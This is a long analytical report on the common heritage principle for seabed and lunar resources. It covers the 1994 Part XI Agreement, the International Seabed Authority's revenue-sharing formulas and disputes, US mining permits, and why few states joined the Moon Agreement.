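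The UN Secretary-General began informal talks on the seabed rules in 1990. In 1992, a British diplomat speaking for the European Community warned in a General Assembly debate (reported on vLex) that universal membership and the necessary money depended on settling the dispute. The talks led to the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, which the General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994.

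The negotiators wrote a second treaty rather than amend the Convention itself. States must read the two together as a single instrument, and the second prevails wherever they conflict. Any state that has joined the Convention since then has automatically accepted both. The negotiators cancelled some old provisions by number but left others to interpretation. Even the International Seabed Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the United Nations Convention* (2025) leaves readers to judge whether some parallel provisions still apply.

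The Agreement could not take effect until 40 states had accepted it, including seven from the Conference's list of early seabed investors. At least five of those seven had to be developed countries. The Agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996.

**Access and costs (Section 1).** Malone had wanted the Authority to accept a government's word that its company was qualified to mine. The Agreement comes close to this for companies that had already done substantial work on the seabed. Such a company meets the financial and technical tests for exploration if its government certifies that it has spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, including a tenth of that sum on the site. The Agreement also required the Authority to start small and grow only as mining developed, to keep members' costs down.

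**The Enterprise (Section 2).** States no longer have to finance the Enterprise. The Authority's staff perform the Enterprise's functions until it becomes independent. Its first mining must be through joint ventures, and it has the same obligations as any other contractor.

The rules for reserved areas changed too. A company that has given up a site now has the first right to work it as the Enterprise's partner. If the Enterprise does not apply to use the site within 15 years, the company may apply for it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years run from the date of the reservation or from the Enterprise's independence, whichever is later. A site that a company gave up for the benefit of developing countries can therefore go back to that company.

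**Votes (Section 3).** The Council keeps its 36 seats, but the Agreement sorts many of its members into four voting groups called chambers. Consumers, investors and exporters each have a chamber of four members, and the developing states with special-interest or regional seats form the fourth chamber. When consensus fails, most substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any one chamber can block them.

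If 33 members want to send more inspectors to mining sites but three of the four investors vote against it, the proposal fails. Developing states can also block a proposal, but they need more votes. If their chamber has 18 members, ten must vote against the proposal.

The Council approves mining plans under a different rule. If the Authority's experts recommend a plan, the Council must accept it unless two-thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two members of a four-seat chamber can therefore prevent a rejection. One member could do this under the 1982 rules, so the Agreement made plans slightly easier to reject.

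The Agreement also reduced the Assembly's independence. The Assembly can now act only on the Council's recommendation on financial matters and on anything else within the Council's competence. A new Finance Committee must make a recommendation before either body takes a decision that costs money.

One consumer seat on the Council is reserved for the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force, which was the United States, if it wants the seat. Because the test is total output on that date, no other country can claim the seat by using more manganese.

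The negotiators kept the rule that the whole Council must agree on how to share the proceeds. If the United States joined and took its seat, it could by itself block a payment to a liberation movement. Nothing else in the Agreement addresses Reagan's objection to such payments.

**Amendments (Section 4).** The Agreement cancelled the review conference. Amendments to the mining rules must now go through the Convention's ordinary procedure, which requires the Council to approve them by consensus before the Assembly votes. An amendment that passes both bodies still binds every party once three-quarters have ratified it, including those that have not, but any Council member can block it before it reaches the Assembly.

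Under Section 5, companies no longer have to promise their technology to the Enterprise. The Enterprise and developing states must look for it on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't get it, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to help, on commercial terms that protect intellectual property. Companies can refuse to sell, although governments have promised to cooperate.

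Section 6 replaces the production limit with international trade rules. Governments may not subsidise seabed mining beyond what those rules allow, or favour seabed metals over metals from land. Exporters such as Zaire lost the protection of the limit, but gained some protection against mines that could survive only with subsidies.

Under Section 7, developing countries that lose export income because of seabed mining can get help from a special fund. The Authority may fill it only from voluntary gifts and from whatever contractors' payments exceed its administrative costs. Section 8 cancelled the $1 million annual fee, the charges on metal sales and the profit shares, and left the Authority to write new financial terms.

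### Why industrial states resisted

Economic interest explains part of the resistance. Industrial states had the companies that would have paid the charges and the factories that needed the metals. Rifkind told the Commons that British industry deeply disliked the cost of the regime and the forced transfer of technology (Hansard, 1984).

But few people expected seabed mining to make money soon. Reagan conceded in July 1982 that market conditions did not justify it, a British Conservative MP did not expect it before 2000, and the West German government ruled it out for the 1980s. France and Japan also had mining interests, but voted for the Convention.

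Mining companies did not always agree with their governments. The Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reported that the hard American line had disturbed some of them, although Malone maintained a year later that US companies supported it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bonn to sign Law of the Sea Treaty* (5 November 1984) reported that Preussag, the leading West German firm in the field, had dropped its opposition because it would get its own site. The newspaper expected West Germany to sign, but the government decided against it three weeks later.

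Ideology also mattered, especially in Washington. The US position hardened when Reagan took office, although the minerals and the companies were the same. Reagan publicly offered to support the treaty if the six conditions were met, but on 29 June 1982 he wrote in his diary that he had decided not to sign even if the seabed provisions were removed. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* quotes the entry as evidence of wider opposition. Free-market beliefs do not fully explain the resistance, though, because France had a Socialist president and still waited for changes before ratifying.

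Fear of precedent fits the timing of the resistance better than economic interest does. A government that expects no mining for twenty years loses little money by accepting a charge on it, but it could lose much more if other countries then demanded the same terms for Antarctica, space or industrial technology. Economic interest is probably the better explanation for which clauses governments attacked, and fear of precedent for why they rejected those clauses even while the seabed nodules were worthless.

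The same poor market made it easier for developing countries to give way in 1994. They were giving up shares in an industry that did not exist and a claim on an Enterprise that nobody had funded. The preamble to the Agreement attributes the changes to political and economic developments, including a growing reliance on markets. This helps explain why the two sides reached a deal when they did, but not the refusals of 1982.

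### Whether the Agreement emptied the principle

Critics, including the legal scholar Peter Payoyo in *Cries of the Sea* (1997), charged that the Agreement had emptied the common heritage principle of its content. Industrial states removed the parts that would have made the principle effective without their consent: a funded Enterprise, a right to buy technology, and a review conference in which a large majority could change the rules.

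Defenders reply that those parts were worth little while the main industrial states stayed outside. The Convention needed 60 ratifications to enter into force, and by September 1984 it had only ten. By November 1998 it had 130 parties, including Britain and Germany, which had both refused to sign in 1984. Some of the others would have joined anyway, but it is hard to see how the Authority could have paid for an Enterprise without the countries that were supposed to lend most of the money.

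Payoyo's charge is strongest on access and governance. A poor country can still apply for a reserved area, but it must find its own capital and buy its own machines, and it can no longer hope to outvote the mining states at a review conference. The charge is weaker on ownership and benefits, because the negotiators reaffirmed that the Area is the common heritage of mankind and kept both the ban on appropriation and the duty to share the proceeds equitably. A country that has contributed nothing therefore still has a claim to a share of the proceeds, though the size of that share remains unfixed.

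### Why the United States stayed out

The Agreement met most of Reagan's conditions. President Bill Clinton signed it in 1994 and sent it to the Senate with the Convention, but conservative opponents have helped prevent the two-thirds majority needed for approval. *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* (Groves, 2007) argued that Reagan would have rejected even the revised version.

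The United States also had less to gain from joining than its negotiators had once thought. According to the United Nations, states negotiated the Convention as a package, so each could accept some losses in exchange for larger gains elsewhere. A maritime power might tolerate the seabed rules, for example, to secure passage for its navy. Malone argued in 1983 that the United States already had its navigation rights under customary law and could keep them without joining. The more widely other states accepted that argument, the less they could ask for in return for those rights.

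In July 2025, after President Trump ordered faster permits under the 1980 mining law, the United States stated its position to the Authority's Assembly in *U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8* (2025). Common Dreams quoted the US representative saying that the Convention's seabed rules do not bind a country that has not joined. Greenpeace (2025) reported that the United States also rejected the common heritage principle, and that Brazil, China and France objected. France had been one of the eight states in the 1984 mining arrangement.

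## What has the seabed regime delivered to non-contributors so far?

No company has begun commercial mining in the Area, so the International Seabed Authority has no mining revenue to share. A country that has put nothing into seabed mining has therefore received no payment in the 56 years since the UN General Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind. It has probably paid a little, because members fund the Authority's running costs through annual dues. The Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) lists a bill of $953 for Cambodia, which joined in February 2026.

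The Authority has rules for exploring the seabed but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. In July 2026, the Council worked through a third revision of the draft and adjourned without adopting it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), delegates still disagreed about environmental limits, how to charge miners for environmental damage, and how to share the proceeds.

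In 2021, Nauru, a Pacific island state now called Naoero in official documents, tried to speed up the work by invoking a clause in the 1994 Agreement. The clause gives the Council two years to finish the rules once a state announces that a company it sponsors intends to apply for a mining contract. The two years ran out in 2023. In July 2026, Nauru's delegate complained that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one".

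By the end of the July session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining, more than a quarter of the Authority's 172 members. They include Malawi, Madagascar, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo, all of which could expect a share of the mining income. Guatemala, which also backs a pause, doubted that anyone could tell whether the income would cover the cost of long-term damage to the sea. These governments see a say in whether to mine the seabed as part of their share in the common heritage.

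### Training places and Council seats

Non-contributors have received some non-monetary benefits. Contractors must train people from developing countries, and 11 contractors offered places in the latest reporting year. The Authority opened joint training and research centres in Qingdao, China, in 2020 and in Alexandria, Egypt, in 2024. The results of the training are less clear. In July, the African Group asked the Authority to study whether the training leads to lasting expertise in the trainees' home countries.

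Non-contributors also hold seats on the Council. In July 2026, the Assembly elected 18 members for terms beginning in January 2027, including Jamaica, Zimbabwe, Kenya, Ghana and Tonga. The Council must agree by consensus on how to share the proceeds, so even Zimbabwe, which has no coast, will be able to block a formula it dislikes. The Assembly also kept a place open for the United States by electing Italy to a seat reserved for large consumers of metals, on the understanding that Italy would give it up if the United States joined.

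Many countries make little use of their vote in the Assembly. Only 85 members attended in July. A fund that helps experts from developing countries attend two of the Authority's committees was overdrawn by $115,418. Forty-nine members were at least two years behind with their dues, and a state that far behind can lose its vote. Six of the 49 had never paid, although those six together owed only $91,263.

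### The revenue formula

The International Seabed Authority's Finance Committee has discussed for several years how to divide mining revenue among members. The Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* compares three formulas. All three give more money to countries with more people, because the seabed belongs to everyone, and to countries with poorer people, because the Convention requires particular consideration for developing states.

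In the simplest formula, each country receives money in proportion to p ÷ y^η, where p is its share of the members' total population and y is its national income per head. The Authority scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The exponent η (eta) determines how strongly the formula favours poor countries. If two countries have the same population and one has half the income per head, the poorer one receives twice as much when η is 1 and four times as much when η is 2. The study tried both values.

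Bangladesh, for example, has almost twice as many people as Germany and about a thirtieth of its income per head. When η is 1, Bangladesh receives about 57 times as much as Germany.

The second formula uses the geometric mean of population share and the inverse of income, which is the square root of p ÷ y before scaling. Square roots shrink large differences, so Bangladesh would receive between seven and eight times as much as Germany. The square root also helps very small states, which would otherwise receive almost nothing because of their small populations. The study favored this formula because it produced the least inequality between countries' shares, and in 2023 the Finance Committee called it a useful starting point.

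The third formula keeps the simple ratio but adds a minimum and a maximum share. Cooper, in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a report by a consultant to the Authority, shows what some members would receive if there were $250 million a year to distribute, with a minimum of about 0.01 per cent and a maximum of 16.31 per cent:

| Member | Share of population | Income per head | Annual payment |
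|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | $40.8 million |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | $17.0 million |
| Bangladesh | 2.45% | $1,613 | $11.3 million |
| Nigeria | 2.93% | $2,387 | $9.1 million |
| Nepal | 0.42% | $925 | $3.4 million |
| Germany | 1.26% | $47,639 | $198,000 |
| Fiji | 0.01% | $5,760 | $28,788 |

Cooper labels these payments as results of the geometric mean, but the numbers fit the third formula with η equal to 1. India reaches the maximum, and without that limit it would receive more than a quarter of the money. Bangladesh's payment is about seven cents per person.

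The $250 million is only an illustration. Consultants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2023 that a typical mine would pay the Authority an average of $90 million to $105 million a year. Cooper thought the site closest to production might pay $240 million to $285 million, because its operator plans to collect about 2.7 times as many nodules a year as the consultants assumed.

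The Authority would have to make deductions before it shared any mining income. Suppose one mine pays it $100 million a year. The Authority's budget for 2027 and 2028 averages about $15 million a year, and would rise once it had mines to inspect. It must also help developing countries whose own mines lose business to seabed mining. Nobody has settled how much this would take, but a 2023 article that Cooper cites assumed a quarter of the Authority's mining income. That would leave about $60 million to share. Under the third formula, Bangladesh would get $2.7 million and Fiji just under $7,000.

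Compensation for countries that mine on land could also use up the whole sum. Oceans North, a conservation group that supports a moratorium, told the Council about an economic study that found mines on land could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would earn that year. South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax revenue. These figures depend on uncertain forecasts of metal prices. The commission meant to assess such losses does not exist yet, because in July the Council again failed to agree on how to elect it.

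Since direct payments would be small, the Finance Committee is also considering a Common Heritage Fund, which would spend the money on ocean research and training. Cooper proposed a formula to cap what each country could receive, but a country would have to submit an acceptable project to get any of it. A fund could do more with $60 million than 172 separate payments could, and might leave something for later generations. The Pew Charitable Trusts, another group that wants a pause, objected that applying for a grant is very different from receiving money that a state is owed. A poor country with few officials to write proposals might get nothing.

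Members have not chosen between payments and a fund. In July, the Assembly asked the Finance Committee to keep working and to present the options to the Council in 2027.

### Who gains from sponsorship

A few small states take part in another way, by sponsoring private companies, which need a member state's sponsorship to get a contract from the Authority. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which signed a 15-year exploration contract in July 2011. Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). Both companies explore reserved areas, which the Convention sets aside for the Enterprise and developing states, and both belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

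Two developing states are sponsoring exploration of sites that somebody else paid to find, which is formally what the drafters of the reserved-area rule wanted. But The Metals Company supplies the capital and would own the metal. The Convention does not set a fee for sponsors, so Nauru's income from a mine would depend mainly on its taxes and its terms with the company. Nauru must also supervise the company, and may be liable for damage if it fails to do so.

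Sponsorship can still be a sensible choice for Nauru. It has about 12,000 people, so under the third formula it would receive the minimum payment, less than $30,000 a year even if the Authority had $250 million to distribute. Almost any royalty on a working mine would be worth more. Sponsorship has also given Nauru unusual influence over the Authority's timetable.

Other non-contributors gain only if the mine pays the Authority well. In July, Malawi and Uganda asked for a sharing system that reaches states that neither sponsor a contractor nor hold a contract. Bombaka and Tippet concluded in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* that developing countries would receive virtually nothing under current proposals and that most of the value would go to a few companies, mainly based in the Global North. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned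 their study. But Cooper, who was working for the Authority, also expected direct payments to be too small to matter to most countries.

The Council has been trying to define when a state has "effective control" of a company it sponsors. Some delegates think a state controls any company it regulates, while others look at who owns and finances the company. The second test would make it much harder for a sponsor to claim control of a foreign firm's subsidiary. In July the Council made some progress by looking at who makes a company's decisions in practice, but it did not agree on a definition.

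### The Enterprise in 2026

States once planned to give the Enterprise enough capital to open a mine. In May 2026, it consisted of an interim director general, Eden Charles, and one research assistant, according to Charles's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026) for the International Seabed Authority. They work in the Authority's secretariat. In July, the Assembly gave the Enterprise a budget of $794,500 for the next two years, about a quarter less than the Secretary-General had first proposed.

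The Enterprise could become independent if the Council receives an application for a joint venture with it or approves another operator's commercial mining plan. In the first case, the Council must also decide whether the venture follows "sound commercial principles", a phrase that neither the Convention nor the 1994 Agreement defines.

Charles has been looking for a partner. He took a draft agreement to a meeting of contractors in Goa in September 2025 and promoted the idea again at an industry conference in Florida that November. By May he was in what he called very encouraging discussions with an unnamed organisation. But some possible partners told him they were reluctant to go ahead without mining rules. The Council can hardly approve a commercial mine without those rules either, so both routes to independence depend on finishing them.

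In a joint venture, the partner would bring the money and the machines, and the Enterprise would have little to offer besides reserved areas. Charles therefore warned the Council about companies' applications, made outside the treaty, for sites in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field in the Pacific. The sites overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, roughly the size of Scotland. If a company mined them under another country's law, the Enterprise would lose part of what it needs to attract a partner.

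The Enterprise can also lose reserved areas within the rules. On 8 September 2025, Impossible Metals Bahrain, a company sponsored by Bahrain, applied to explore some of them. The Enterprise had the first right to these sites, but Charles told the Secretary-General the next day that he had no objection. He had one assistant and no capital, so he could not have developed the sites himself. Bahrain is wealthy, but the seabed rules do not define "developing state". The Authority's experts were still considering the application in May.

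### Mining under American law

In March 2025, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine in international waters under the 1980 US law. On 24 April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, directing federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining off the American coast and beyond national jurisdiction.

A company needs an exploration licence and then a commercial recovery permit, but The Metals Company applied for both together. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, published the application in August 2026, according to the company's announcement, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). US officials had told the Authority's Council in July that such notices did not mean approval.

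Two conservation groups sued on 30 September over NOAA's certification of the company's exploration application, a step that comes before a licence. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), they complained that NOAA had not let the public see studies of the likely environmental effects or the evidence that the company qualified.

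The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected a decision on the licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by 5 December.

These applications are separate from the leases the US government awarded in November. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported that a private company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. Those leases cover federal waters, which are under US jurisdiction and so outside the Area, and the United States therefore does not have to share the proceeds as common heritage.

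The Metals Company's application does concern the Area. If NOAA grants the permit and the company starts mining, it would owe the Authority nothing under American law. A country like Malawi would then lose its share of that mine's royalties, however small, and any say in how the company worked the site.

### Whether the principle binds a state outside the treaty

At the July 2026 Assembly, the United States argued that the Convention's seabed rules are contractual, so they bind only the states that accepted them. In the American view, the custom that binds every state is the freedom of the high seas, which is older than the Convention and still includes a freedom to mine. On this account, nodules, like fish, belong to whoever collects them, provided the collector respects other states' freedom to do the same.

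Other governments replied that the Authority alone may regulate mining in the Area. France and Spain said that mining outside its control would violate international law, and the African Group insisted that no state may appropriate any part of the seabed or its resources. Their best evidence is that states have widely accepted the principle. No state voted against the 1970 Declaration, and nearly every coastal country has since joined the Convention.

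The United States is right about the treaty, so the dispute is about customary international law, which may include some parts of the principle and not others. There is a good case that custom bars states from claiming the seabed as territory. It is harder to show that custom gives an organisation created by treaty the sole right to issue mining licences. Even Wolfrum, who thought in 1983 that the principle had become custom, did not think that the principle by itself prohibited mining outside the Convention.

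A state can also avoid being bound by a new custom if it objects persistently while the custom is forming. The United States passed its mining law in 1980 and refused to sign the Convention in 1982. But it supported the 1970 Declaration and signed the 1994 Agreement, so its record of objection is not entirely consistent.

The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, proposed that the Authority seek legal advice on some of this from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. In her draft, she asked whether the ban on appropriation had become customary law, and what members must do when someone claims part of the Area or acquires minerals from it. China wanted to ask directly whether a non-party breaks international law by mining there, and what other states may do about it.

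Russia supported requesting an opinion, but many members wanted more time. Singapore complained that it had received the draft too late, Australia said nobody had yet established the need for one, and Antigua and Barbuda feared that a narrow answer could weaken the Authority. The Assembly postponed the decision to 2027 and asked Malta to lead work on the wording.

The questions about members' duties may matter most in practice. Under Article 137 of the Convention, members must not recognise rights to minerals that a company has acquired outside the system. If an American company lifted nodules under a US permit and shipped them to a refinery in Japan or South Korea, the United States might have no duty to the Authority, but the country with the refinery would. The permit would be worth much less if members refused to let their companies process or buy the metal. Otherwise, a non-party could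 take the minerals and sell them to countries that had promised to share them.

### NORI and TOML against the Authority

The American applications also led to a dispute inside the Authority. In July 2025, the Council asked the Secretary-General to get more information from contractors that might be breaking their contracts. Contractors must accept the Authority's control over mining in the Area, and the Council wanted to know whether any of them were helping to bypass it. Greenpeace has alleged that the contractors NORI and TOML collected data under their contracts which their parent company then used in its American application.

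In January 2026, the Secretary-General wrote to 21 contractors. All replied that they knew of no breach, but two argued that the request was unlawful. By March, the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission had identified two contractors for closer attention. One of them, NORI, had until 31 May to answer the commission's questions. When NORI asked what the legal basis was, the commission's chair replied that the commission was not in session.

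NORI and TOML brought cases against the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber in early June. These were the chamber's first contentious cases, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). NORI asked the judges to suspend the inquiry until they had decided the case, and to stop the Authority from using the inquiry against NORI's request for a contract extension. The Authority asked the judges to reject both companies' requests and make the companies pay its costs.

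The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) summarises the reasoning behind the Chamber's 18 July ruling in NORI's case. The Convention does not allow the judges to review how the Authority uses its discretion, but they held that they could probably examine whether it had followed a fair procedure. They found that NORI had a plausible right to due process and that the inquiry put this right at real and imminent risk.

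The judges let the inquiry continue, but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain the procedure and its questions well enough for NORI to answer them. They also told both sides not to make the dispute worse. The Authority pointed out in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that the orders did not decide the claims themselves. The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the orders as a step towards predictable rules for companies that had invested heavily. In *Before Exploitation Begins*, Hong (2026) thought the orders preserved the Authority's power to supervise contractors while limiting how it may do so.

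The limits are reasonable, since a company that may lose its contract should know what it is accused of. But the case shows that a contractor's rights are much easier to enforce than a non-contributor's. NORI, which had a contract, obtained a court order in about six weeks. Malawi has a treaty right to an equitable share, but it has no definite sum to claim in court until the Council and Assembly adopt a formula.

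On 20 July, two days after the order, the Council approved NORI's request to extend its exploration contract. Several members, including Brazil, France and Germany, said the approval did not settle whether NORI had complied with its obligations. The inquiry continues.

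## Why did so few states join the Moon Agreement?

The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement on 5 December 1979, three years before states finished the seabed rules. The agreement creates no mining company, charges no fees and doesn't require anyone to sell technology, so it lacks most of what industrial states disliked about the seabed regime. Yet only 17 states belong to it, about a tenth as many as have joined the 1982 Convention. None of the 17 has an established orbital rocket of its own.

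### Article 11

The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) sets out the common heritage rules in Article 11. Article 1 extends them to asteroids, planets and every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth.

Article 11(1) of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It adds that the principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", so it is hard for a country to argue that the seabed rules also apply on the Moon.

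Paragraph 2 repeats the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation. Paragraph 3 bars any state, company, organisation or person from owning the Moon's surface, the ground beneath it, or natural resources "in place". A state that builds a base does not own the land under it. The words "in place" may allow a miner to own ice once it has been dug up.

Paragraph 4 gives all parties an equal right to explore and use the Moon, and paragraph 6 asks them to report any resources they find. In paragraph 5, they promise to set up an international regime for mining when it is "about to become feasible", but the agreement does not define when that is. Under Article 18, the parties can hold a conference on the question if a third of them request it and a majority agree, but they have never done so. Six of the present 17 could request one and nine could approve it, so they could lawfully meet to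 write rules for lunar mining without any country that is able to mine there.

Paragraph 7 lists the purposes of the future regime: safe and orderly development, rational management, wider opportunities to use the resources, and equitable sharing of the benefits. Paragraph 8 requires all resource activities to be compatible with those purposes.

The Moon Agreement's sharing clause, unlike its seabed counterpart, gives a stated claim to countries that have contributed to exploration as well as to those that have not. The Convention singles out developing states and peoples without independence for particular consideration. The Moon Agreement promises "special consideration" both to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that have contributed "either directly or indirectly" to exploring the Moon.

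The clause rewarding countries that contributed to lunar exploration is broad. It covers indirect contributions, so Australia could claim credit for its radio dishes, which relayed television pictures of the first Moon landing. It also rewards countries for exploring whether or not they mine, so the United States could seek credit for the Apollo landings even if another country dug up the ice.

The drafters did not say how much weight to give need and how much to give effort. Suppose the regime has $1 billion to share, and a country has 2 per cent of the world's need but took no part in exploration. That country would receive $18 million if 90 per cent of the money were distributed according to need and the rest according to effort, but only $2 million if 10 per cent were distributed according to need. Either result could be defended under the text. But the benefits are shared among "all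 States Parties", so a poor country that stayed outside the agreement could not claim anything under it.

### Who joined, and who left

The agreement needed five ratifications to enter into force. *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022) reports that Austria supplied the fifth in June 1984, and that no state that launches its own astronauts has ever ratified it.

The United Nations lists the 17 parties as Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uruguay and Venezuela. Kazakhstan hosts the Baikonur launch site, but Russia operates it. Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands take part in launches through the European Space Agency. France and India, which have their own rockets, signed the agreement in the early 1980s and never ratified it.

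The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* also lists Colombia as a party from the day it ratified in March 2024. This is probably a mistake, because the agreement takes effect 30 days after a state ratifies, and the UN space committee's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (COPUOS, 2025) still listed 17 parties in January 2025, compared with 116 for the Outer Space Treaty.

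Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012 and gave notice on 5 January 2023 that it would leave a year later. According to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, it was the first state to withdraw from a UN space treaty, and it had signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led alternative, less than six months before giving notice. The government gave no reason. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* suggests that it may have joined to take part in any future negotiations over space minerals. If so, the Accords were a more useful forum by 2023.

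Why most developing countries stayed out is less obvious, since the sharing clause was written largely for them. The most likely reason is that a claim to share in lunar mining is worth little unless the countries that might mine have accepted it. A poor country that joined would take on some duties, and its claim would apply only to 17 states, none of which had lunar mines. The Moon Agreement also had no equivalent of the Convention's rules on coastal waters and navigation to attract countries that expected no income from mining.

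### The American campaign

American diplomats helped negotiate the Moon Agreement, and the Carter administration's State Department defended it. Its most energetic opponents were members of the L5 Society, which Carolyn and Keith Henson had founded in 1975 to promote the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for cities in space. O'Neill wanted to build the cities from lunar ore, so members saw a treaty about lunar ore as a threat to the project.

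The society hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had worked on the seabed negotiations, and its members lobbied Congress. Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to oppose the agreement. A Senate subcommittee held hearings in July 1980. Carter left office without signing the agreement, and no president has sent it to the Senate for a vote.

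Much of the argument was about whether Article 11 imposed a moratorium on mining. Opponents feared that nobody could mine until an international regime existed, and that other countries could delay the regime indefinitely. They had some reason to worry, because in 1969 the General Assembly had declared that states should not exploit the deep seabed until they had agreed on a regime for it. Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel and a leading US negotiator, replied that the Moon Agreement contained no moratorium. On his reading, the words "in place" meant that a miner would own whatever it removed, even before the regime existed.

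The text supports Hosenball. No paragraph prohibits mining, and paragraph 8 sets conditions for resource activities but does not require the regime to be in place first. But the commercial risk remained. A company could spend billions on a lunar mine and have a conference impose heavy royalties on it ten years later, so investors might stay away even though mining was legal.

The L5 Society's campaign helps to explain why the United States refused to join, but the Soviet Union faced no such lobby at home and did not sign either. LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* attributes both countries' absence mainly to the common heritage clause. The agreement contained no fees or forced sales, so this explanation supports the view that governments feared the principle would set a precedent.

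### Title to what a company extracts

Some governments have since given companies what the L5 Society wanted. A 2015 US law lets American companies own and sell the ice they extract from the Moon or the metal they extract from asteroids. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. These governments say they are not claiming territory, because a company would own the ice it extracts but not the crater it came from. None of the four laws requires companies to share their proceeds with other countries.

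In April 2020, President Trump ordered the State Department to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. That October, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" (quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*).

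The Accords have spread quickly. Shaw (2026), in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, reported that Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026. France and India have signed. At least eight of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties have also signed, including Australia, Mexico and Morocco, according to a May list in Behind the Black's *Botswana to sign the Artemis Accords*.

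A country can belong to the Moon Agreement and sign the Artemis Accords without openly contradicting itself, because the Agreement bans ownership only of resources that are still in place. But parties to the Agreement have promised to help set up a regime for sharing the benefits from those resources, and the Accords contain no such promise.

Non-contributors may still get something from the Accords. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) reported that Mike Gold, who helped write the Accords, said NASA was inviting every signatory to take part in developing its planned Moon base. For a small country, a minor role in an existing programme may be worth more than a share of a regime that does not exist. But the United States could withdraw the invitation.

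Comparing 77 with 17 also exaggerates the Accords' success, because signing them creates no legal duties. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind* suggests that the Accords might be an attempt by developed states to weaken the principle's influence on space mining. It predicts that developing states will press for benefit sharing anyway once mining approaches.

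### The UN working group

Developing states already have a place to press for it. In 2021, the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee set up a working group on space resources, which is drafting non-binding principles. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) separates the points members broadly agreed on from those they did not.

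Members broadly agreed that all states should have free access to the Moon, that no state may appropriate it, and that those conducting resource activities should give due regard to countries that cannot yet do so. They did not agree on the Accords' central claim about resources, that extraction is compatible with the ban on appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the clause containing that claim as still unsettled in October 2025.

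Members also did not agree on benefit sharing. The July 2025 draft lists equitable sharing, with regard for states "whether or not they are engaged in such activities", only as a subject that members might develop in a later revision, and even that suggestion lacked general support. The draft calls space "the province of all humankind" and leaves out the phrase "common heritage".

Steven Freeland, who chairs the group, reported in April 2026 that members hoped to reach consensus by 2027. He promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six more meetings before the next annual session, according to *Outer Space*, a United Nations transcript of the meeting. But the US delegation told the same session that no further binding agreements were needed, according to another UN transcript. If the US keeps that position, non-contributors can hope for a nonbinding recommendation at most.

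### Whether rules are easier to agree early

Many people conclude from disputes like these that states should settle the rules before anyone can exploit a resource. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) made this argument about the Moon. They recalled how colonisation had harmed people, and thought that clear rules would prevent conflict and attract investment. They also thought most criticism of the Moon Agreement was unjustified.

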